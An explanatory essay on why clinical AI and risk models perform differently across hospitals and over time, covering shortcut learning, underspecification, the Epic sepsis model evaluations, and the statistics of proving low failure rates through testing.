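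Tools that read patient records depend on how staff fill in those records rather than on a scanner. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists differences in coding and documentation among the causes of shift. The AI product itself also changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that makers of commercial mammography models update them regularly. Each customer's instructions to a language model are also part of the installed system. A hospital that instructs a chatbot to refer every question about doses to a pharmacist has installed a different system from a hospital that instructs it to answer briefly, even if both use the same model.

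The tool's safety also depends on how staff respond to it. Suppose it flags 80% of dangerous cases at two hospitals, and nobody notices the cases it misses. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both. At one hospital, staff act in time on 95% of the correct alerts, so 76% of the patients in danger get help. At the other, which is short of nurses at night, staff act in time on 60%, so only 48% get help.

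Procedures also vary between sites, which can change what happens after an AI makes a mistake. Kelly and colleagues found that some British screening services send a mammogram to a panel only if its two readers disagree, while others also do so when both readers want to recall the woman for further tests. If an AI replaces one reader, and both it and the human wrongly flag a healthy woman, she goes straight to further tests at the first kind of service, but a panel could still clear her at the second.

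### Clues that work at only one hospital

A model may also learn to recognise the equipment or the hospital's routine instead of the disease. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays, and it detected fractures in held-out X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. They suspected that it was using clues other than broken bones. From the image alone, a similar network could identify the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, and could often identify whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority.

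To find out, they chose test X-rays so that the patients with and without fractures were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. The AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the groups on hospital variables, including the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to chance. A random selection of about the same size gave 0.77, so the smaller test set didn't cause the drop. The hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89 without any image.

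The original AUROC of 0.78 fairly measured how well the model would do at that hospital, as long as the hospital's routine stayed the same. But the model would lose one of its clues at a hospital that takes every hip X-ray on one scanner, and that clue could become misleading at a hospital that uses its scanners for different patients. Not every model depends on such clues. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on another team's hip-fracture model, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on.

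### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Some misleading clues, such as surgeons' ink marks around suspicious moles, are so useful in the training data that any accurate model will rely on them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models trained in the same way often fail differently at a new site, which these shared clues alone would not explain. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Those models may behave very differently elsewhere, and the developer can't tell them apart by testing on that data.

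They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the early case counts fit both equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and less than 5% in the second. More precise counts from the same early weeks wouldn't settle which is right.

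A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, which leaves much more room for this. Developers usually start training from random values and show the network its examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the final stage of training. The models' AUROCs varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the extra variation.

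They found the same problem in models that predict kidney injury from the records of more than 700,000 American veterans. Staff usually take the relevant blood test in the morning, as part of a routine set, and repeat it at other times for patients they are worried about. The time of a test is therefore a clue to the patient's risk, but that clue would change at a hospital with a different routine. They trained 15 models with similar accuracy, then shifted the recorded times and removed blood results that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models got worse, and their performance varied more from one model to another. Of two models that differed only in their random seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and the two models' decisions mostly flipped at different points in patients' records.

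Later research has found similar gaps in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. On speech like the training recordings, the versions' error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points. On a more varied public collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the version that did best on familiar speech did worst. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence researchers need, given this variation, to call one medical-imaging model better than another.

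Mathematical proof doesn't remove the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) covers networks for which a verifier tries to prove that small changes to an image can't alter the answer. How often the proof succeeds depends on the random seed used in training. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one set of images also did well on another, but for images of frost on Mars the correlation was weak. If a developer trains many networks and keeps the one with the most proofs, its advantage may not carry over to other images.

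Underspecification makes the developer's test less informative about every copy of a model, but it doesn't make identical copies differ from one another, because they share one set of weights. Hospitals that retrain their copies, as they do with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, each get a new draw from the set of possible models. When a developer retrains a model for an update, all customers get a new draw, even if the new version gets the same test score.

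D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a model on cases chosen to differ from the training data in ways that matter for its use. They also suggest restricting what a model can rely on, which need not reduce accuracy. A kidney model trained without the times did just as well on the ordinary test.

### Why no prediction model stays validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and ways of measuring vary between places and change over time. They think a study at one hospital in one year can't justify calling a model "externally valid". They still want many more such studies, including one at each hospital before it starts using a model, and they want hospitals to keep monitoring the model afterwards.

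Their conclusion depends on treating a model's validity as permanent and universal. Good evidence can support a narrower claim about one version at one hospital in one year. But that claim will go out of date, and testing at more hospitals doesn't prevent that.

EuroSCORE, for example, predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Its developers used data from 14,781 patients at 128 centres in eight European countries, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. Van Calster and colleagues report that researchers checked its predictions on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted that 7.6% would die, and 2.8% did.

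Predicted deaths rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Actual deaths fell, probably because care improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients. So P(x) moved towards patients with higher scores, while P(y|x) fell for a given score. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only the ranking would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual deaths. By 2011, a hospital whose patients died at twice the national rate would still have had fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted.

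EuroSCORE's developers released a new version, EuroSCORE II, based on a larger and more recent group of patients. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* compared the two at a Dutch hospital where 2.4% of 2,296 patients died. The median predicted risk was 10.7% under one form of the old score and 1.6% under the new one, which the paper describes as an underestimate. The new score may have been more accurate than its median suggests, because a few patients with very high predicted risks raise the average but not the median.

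More flexible methods don't seem to prevent drift. Another team used several techniques, including neural networks, to build kidney-injury models on 2003 data from American veterans' hospitals, and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their AUROCs stayed at around 0.75.

### When a tool changes the outcomes it predicts

Using a tool can also cause drift. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes this point about T-MACS, a tool that helps emergency doctors diagnose heart attacks. Once doctors act on its predictions, they change which patients they see and how the inputs relate to the outcomes, which can make the tool perform worse.

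Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% risk of death under usual care, so 200 of them would die. Doctors see the warnings and give extra treatment, which prevents half of those deaths, so only 100 die. An auditor who compares predictions with outcomes will find that the model overestimates the risk by a factor of two. EuroSCORE's error looked much the same, though better care in general could explain it. The auditor can't tell from these figures whether the error comes from doctors responding to the warnings or from better care in general, because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without the extra treatment. The effect of the warnings also varies from site to site, since it depends on how quickly and how well staff respond.

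Retraining the model, the usual remedy for drift, can then do harm. A model retrained on the hospital's new records will predict a 10% risk for patients like these. If doctors give the extra treatment only when the predicted risk is above 15%, they will stop giving it to these patients, and deaths will return to about 200 in every 1,000.

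## What happened when clinical AI moved between hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. Epic had built it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and told customers that the model's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients there, from December 2018 to October 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for these hospitalisations.

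Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Many of the misses may have done no harm, because 60% of those patients got antibiotics in time anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model flagged 183 septic patients (7% of the cases) whose antibiotics were late, and these are the patients it could have helped most.

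### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the result. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the Michigan team had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Epic said that a higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses better, and that without the model, staff might have missed the 183 patients.

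The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan's hospital committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for real alerts, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of cases the model missed, which was already 67%. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

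Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a better explanation in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. He points out that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh thought Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it, though he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

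Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing of predictions matters. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, each time excluding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
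| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before that point and before staff had started tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The hospital and the model are the same in every row, yet the AUROC ranges from very good to slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. If a model receives those orders as inputs, its predictions can partly reflect what the doctor already suspects. So the fall from Epic's 0.76–0.83 to Michigan's 0.63 is poor evidence that the model got worse when it moved. It may never have been very good at warning doctors about sepsis they hadn't noticed, even at the hospitals where Epic developed it.

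In response to this study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations using the model in clinical practice had published results including 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes earlier. Both the study and these results could be right, because a late alert might still prompt a doctor who suspects sepsis but hasn't acted on it. But hospitals that install an alarm often train staff and change procedures at the same time, so a fall in deaths doesn't by itself show that the model's predictions were accurate.

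### Nine hospitals, one model

Definitions matter less when one team scores the same model at several hospitals. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon Health and Science University and Washington University did this with more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from very sick patients' other conditions, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

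Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital.

| Hospital | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 12.0% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Even the smallest hospital contributed about 34,000 encounters, so chance explains very little of the variation between sites. No hospital reached the bottom of Epic's range.

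The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC depends heavily on Hospitals A and B. It is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without those two. Hospital H had less sepsis than Hospital E and a much lower AUROC. A tenth hospital with a sepsis rate of 12% would have had good reason to worry about how well the model would perform there. At a hospital with a rate of 6%, the AUROC could have been anywhere from 0.60 to 0.72, and the hospital would have had to test the model to find out.

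### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The company also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection and organ damage. A spokesperson said the lack of a single accepted definition is one of the hardest things about sepsis.

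The new model is clearly better. When Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, the old one had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new one did better at every site. At Michigan, the old version had performed very poorly on predictions made before staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. On such predictions, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

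It still produces a lot of false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop in the next 12 hours. An AUROC for a whole hospital stay can hide this. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers judge these models patient by patient, for example by each patient's highest score, but a nurse has to respond to one score at a time. When Wong and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86.

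The study by Wong and colleagues has a weakness that is hard to avoid once a tool is in use. Sepsis-3, as they applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The alert then helps create the case it appears to have predicted. They found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the switch, which is reassuring. But all four sites had already been using alerts from the old model, which may have raised the recorded rate before the switch.

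Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, avoided the problem by running the new version without showing clinicians the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* covers 198,494 encounters there in 2024. The AUROC varied little between types of hospital. It was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at two small critical access hospitals. It varied more with the definition of sepsis, as the same scores gave 0.94 under Medicare's definition and 0.85 under the one used for national surveillance.

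Mass General Brigham had first trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters, and the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied had also tuned theirs. The second version's good record is therefore evidence that Epic's method works when a hospital applies it to its own data, but much weaker evidence about how a finished model from elsewhere performs. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

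### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University built its own sepsis prediction model, Sepsis Watch, from its North Carolina hospital's records from 2014 and 2015, and has used it there since 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio, two attached to hospitals and two standing alone. The setting differed from Duke's in state and type of hospital, and the visits took place in 2020 and 2021, five years after the training records and during the pandemic. The model's AUROCs were 0.919, 0.906, 0.960 and 0.928, all higher than the 0.882 it scored on held-out patients at Duke.

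Differences in the patients studied probably explain part of the contrast with Epic's first version. Most people who visit an emergency department go home the same day, and it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle as lower risk than someone with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC of Epic's second version was 0.92 among patients sent home from the emergency department and 0.75 among those admitted from it. The studies that found the first version performed poorly covered hospitalized patients. Valan and colleagues also counted only the first 36 hours of each visit, and Wong and colleagues found that sepsis that starts early seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward.

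Easier patients can't be the whole explanation, because Wong and colleagues also included emergency visits, and Epic's first version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on them. Duke had trained its model on a better target, defining sepsis by vital signs, a blood culture order and evidence of organ damage, and the team used the same definition in Ohio. Epic's first version was trained on billing codes, which vary with each hospital's billing habits, but outside researchers evaluated it against clinical criteria.

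Valan and colleagues did not show that Sepsis Watch would have passed every test that Epic's model failed. They stopped counting predictions once a patient met the criteria for sepsis, which corresponds to the second row of the Michigan table, but they did not also exclude predictions made after staff had begun to act. That exclusion lowered the Epic model's score from 0.62 to 0.47. Sepsis Watch also receives medication records as inputs, so some of its accuracy may come from doctors' suspicions. The study was retrospective, and some of its authors were from the Duke institute that runs the model.

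The four departments also differed more than their AUROCs suggest. If each set its threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct, Sepsis Watch would catch 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department, 71% at the second hospital department, 61% at one of the standalone departments and 27% at the other. That last department had the highest AUROC, 0.960. Sepsis was probably rarer there, so the department would need a much stricter threshold to keep false alarms down to four in five alerts. Valan and colleagues describe the model's performance as varying little between sites, which is fair for ranking patients. But a manager at the fourth department who expected to catch three-quarters of cases would have caught only about a quarter at that level of alert accuracy.

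### Eye clinics in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, and a photograph of the back of the eye often shows the damage before the patient notices anything. Google developed a system that grades these photographs, and clinics in Thailand, which has few eye specialists, began using it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of the clinics. They found that local conditions affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work.

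The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses often took them in rooms that weren't dark enough, and they had no time to keep trying while other patients waited. Patients whose photographs were rejected were referred to a specialist even if the nurse could see nothing wrong, and the trip could take a day. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

None of this would count as an error in an ordinary accuracy test, because researchers usually leave out ungradable images. Rejecting a bad photograph is also the cautious choice. But if a clinic screens 1,000 people and has to refer a fifth of them only because their photographs can't be graded, it sends away 200 people, and those who can't afford the journey may go unscreened. A sensitivity figure calculated from good photographs wouldn't have shown this problem.

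*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported a prospective study at several sites in Thailand's national screening programme. According to Retinal Physician, a trade magazine, the system matched retina specialists in real time. That is much stronger evidence than a test on stored images, because the system screened patients as they arrived. The result is also consistent with the nurses' experience, since a system can grade as well as a specialist and still be hard to use in a clinic with bright windows and a poor connection.

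### Mammography in Germany

A German study called PRAIM is probably the best large example of clinical AI working well across many sites. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Germany. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) compared screening with and without a commercial AI product at 12 sites, covering 463,094 women. The product marked some mammograms as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to clear one it had scored as highly suspicious. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the AI and 38.3 without it.

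If the AI caused the whole difference, it helped find about 260 extra cancers among the 260,739 women in its group. The study covered everyday screening by 119 radiologists, so the result doesn't depend on a few enthusiasts or carefully chosen images.

However, radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI, so women weren't assigned to the two groups at random. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but if radiologists tended to use the AI on cases that looked more suspicious in ways the adjustment didn't capture, the AI would get credit for cancers that were easier to find. The study also counted cancers that screening found. To learn how many screening missed, researchers have to wait to see which women are diagnosed before their next screening.

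An average over 12 sites can also hide poor results at one of them, as with Hospital J in the earlier example. The Swiss results make this more plausible, because they depended heavily on the make of X-ray machine. German radiologists still read the mammograms themselves, which should limit the harm if the product performs badly at a site. PRAIM therefore supports a claim about radiologists who use this product in German screening. It gives much less support for replacing one of the two radiologists, or for using the product with a type of machine that none of the 12 sites had.

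### Recalls

Recalls offer a wider view than case studies because companies have to report them whether or not a researcher has chosen to study the tool. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the agency's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, in 182 events. Errors of diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events, and most of the rest involved slow or lost functions.

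About 43% of the recall events came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for other devices that took the same regulatory route. That is a share of events, not of devices. The 60 recalled devices had three events each on average, so a few troublesome products count many times. Many AI devices were also new when the study ended and hadn't had time for a late recall, which raises the share of early ones.

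Lee and colleagues also give a survival estimate, which allows for devices with short histories. It implies that 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. The risk is highest in the first year, at about twice the yearly rate of the next two. One would expect this pattern if ordinary use exposes faults that testing before authorisation missed.

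Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of authorisation. Most AI devices reach the American market by a route that doesn't require tests on patients. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, told MedTech Dive that companies skip the tests because they aren't required to run them.

A second team found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The team still concludes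 that missing evidence is associated with more recalls. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with no difference. With only 43 recalled devices, it would be hard to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

Neither study shows how often AI devices fail at a particular hospital. A recall applies to a product and happens only after somebody has noticed a fault, reported it and traced it to the device. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, and an update is the obvious way to repair an AI product. The FDA's database also doesn't record when a hospital raises a threshold, as the London team did with Google's mammography AI, or switches off an alarm that its nurses ignore. A recall rate of 5% or 6% is therefore best read as a lower limit on the share of devices with serious faults.

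### Who tests and who publishes

Published reports could make a tool look worse or better than it is. Suppose 100 hospitals adopt a tool, and it works well at 80 of them and badly at 20. If half of the disappointed hospitals publish their results and only a tenth of the satisfied ones do, journals will carry ten bad reports and eight good ones, and the tool will look like a failure. If embarrassment keeps all but one of the disappointed hospitals from publishing, there will be one bad report and eight good ones, and the tool will look better than it is. A reader who sees only the journals can't tell what share of each group published.

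Site selection seems to have affected both Epic's own tests and outside tests of its models. Developers choose the sites for their own tests, and Epic's published range for its first sepsis model came from three sites. Outside tests come mostly from university hospitals, which have the staff to run them and unusually sick patients. Wong and colleagues found that the second version did worse at the two health systems that were each represented only by a large referral hospital. Outside studies may therefore make Epic's models look somewhat worse than they are at an ordinary community hospital.

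There is also less independent evidence than the number of studies suggests. Patel and colleagues found three outside studies of the first sepsis model that met their standards, and averaged the results to get an AUROC of 0.65. Two of the three used Michigan patients from overlapping periods, so some hospitalisations probably count twice. The average covers only the handful of hospitals that happened to be studied, out of hundreds using the model.

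Researchers also choose which patients to test a tool on, and that choice can affect its score. Epic offers an index that predicts which patients are likely to die and might want to discuss end-of-life care. It averages 0.89 in Epic's own results but only 0.76 in the three outside studies. Two of those studies covered only cancer patients and reported 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered older adults in general and reported 0.82. A good part of the gap may come from using the index to rank people who were all gravely ill. Outside results were much closer to Epic's own for its deterioration index, which warns that a patient may soon need intensive care or die. Fifteen outside results average 0.79, against Epic's 0.80, although they range from 0.63 to 0.85.

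Small hospitals are the hardest to study because they rarely have researchers and see few cases. The Mass General Brigham study did include two critical access hospitals, because they belong to a large academic group. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in 11,215 visits over almost six months.

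## How much failure-free testing supports a given bound

In this section, we assume that an AI tool and the conditions it works in never change, and that each use is an independent draw from the same pool of cases. Real hospitals and roads don't meet these assumptions, but the assumptions let us calculate how much a test can establish under ideal conditions.

If the tool fails harmfully with probability p on each use, its chance of getting through n uses without a harmful failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% frequentist bound is the value of p at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke:

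(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A tool that completes 10,000 uses without a failure could therefore fail as often as 3 times in 10,000. Increasing the confidence to 99% raises that bound only to 4.6 in 10,000, but lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many failure-free uses.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and it usually has to be for the tool to pass. A tool that fails once in 10,000 uses on average has a failure rate one-third of the bound, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 uses without a failure. For a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the bound.

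### From a failure rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. Suppose 500 hospitals together use the tool 100,000 times a day. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30 harmful failures a day, or about 11,000 a year, even though the tool had no failures in its test. Each hospital would see one about every 17 days, which staff could easily attribute to bad luck.

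To bring the bound down to one failure a day across all the hospitals, testers would need 300,000 failure-free uses. For one failure a year, they would need about 110 million. In general, to show with 95% confidence that a tool will cause no more than one expected failure over some period, testers need about three times as many failure-free uses as there will be real uses in that period. Testing alone therefore can't rule out harm when a developer tests a tool far less than its customers will use it.

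### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, testers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

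That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. The table gives the miles needed for three claims, all with 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
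| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row assumes the car's rate is about the same as a human driver's. If the car is only 5% better, it would take 215 billion miles to show the difference in deaths.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testers can learn about them much sooner. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 544 crashes. But even if nobody had died in those miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

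### One failure in a billion hours

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the even stricter aviation rule that a critical system on a civil aircraft should fail catastrophically less than once in 10⁹ hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

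After t hours without a failure, a Bayesian assessor with no prior opinion should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to a further s hours without one. This is one half when s equals t, so 1,000 failure-free hours give only even odds of another 1,000. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first need to observe a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait for a failure would be more than a million years with one copy, 114 years with 10,000 copies, and about a year with a million. A widely used AI system can therefore produce evidence that no test programme could, but only after release, when its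 failures harm the public.

The number of decisions tested matters more than the number of hours. A flight control system makes about ten decisions a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system that makes only one decision a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, the testing time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. A diagnostic tool used once per patient is closer to this kind of system than a car is. But testers also have to find out whether each diagnosis was right, which can take a biopsy or months of follow-up.

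Developers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but this approach can have diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini show this with the test records of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

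A repair can also add a new fault. Zhao and colleagues point out that a trend of improvement doesn't guarantee that the latest update helped, and extrapolating the trend won't reveal a bad update until the next failure. This is a particular worry for neural networks, because retraining one to fix a single fault can change its behaviour on many other inputs.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

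A Bayesian assessor can combine the test with other evidence about the system. But Bayes' theorem needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and hardly anyone can justify one. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors often choose a distribution for mathematical convenience. This adds assumptions that nobody has evidence for, and when a test produces no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the answer.

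With their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to specify much less and assumes the worst about everything else. For example, the claim might be that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a limit of p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The developer has aimed for a car 100 times safer, with a rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor mainly has to state the probability, θ, that the car meets this goal.

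Infinitely many prior distributions are compatible with that belief. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident in the claim after n miles without a death. A clean record counts most in favour of the very safest cars, so the worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, would support the claim if any of it fell between ε and p, so the worst case puts all of it above p. Among cars that bad, those barely over the limit have the best chance of a clean record, so it all goes there. That leaves only two kinds of car, and Bayes' theorem gives

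confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

No other prior that fits the assessor's belief gives a lower figure.

The formula is easier to follow as odds. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the car meets its goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the starting odds by about 2.1. Over 69 million miles, a car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of no failures, and a car at the limit has a 47% chance. The ratio is 2.1, so 69 million miles is enough.

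An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at odds of 1 to 9. The test then has to multiply those odds by 171, which takes 476 million failure-free miles. An assessor who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's 275 million.

An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test miles. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything except this starting belief, so its conclusion depends on whether anyone can justify that belief. The assessor also can't use the method to claim a rate below ε, however far the car drives without a death, because nothing in the starting belief supports a lower rate.

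### Where the starting belief could come from

A developer's track record is one possible source of evidence. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a development method, and the method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that it will succeed next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row would justify a probability of 90%. But someone must have shown that each of the eight earlier products met the goal. If the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, showing this would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death for each product. Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that earlier software projects are usually similar enough to the new one for the calculation to apply.

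Zhao and colleagues put more hope in verified guards, such as a simple program that brings the car to a safe stop. The starting belief would come from how often similar verified systems turned out to be free of dangerous faults over long use. This seems the most promising source when the guard doesn't rely on AI, but Zhao and colleagues leave open how to justify beliefs as strong as self-driving cars would need.

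Expert judgement is another possibility. Salako and Muhammad describe formal methods in which experts review the evidence and then rate how surprised they would be by various failures. Assessors of American nuclear plants have used such methods when they had too little data. These methods reduce some known biases and make a judgement easier to inspect, but they can't supply experience the experts lack.

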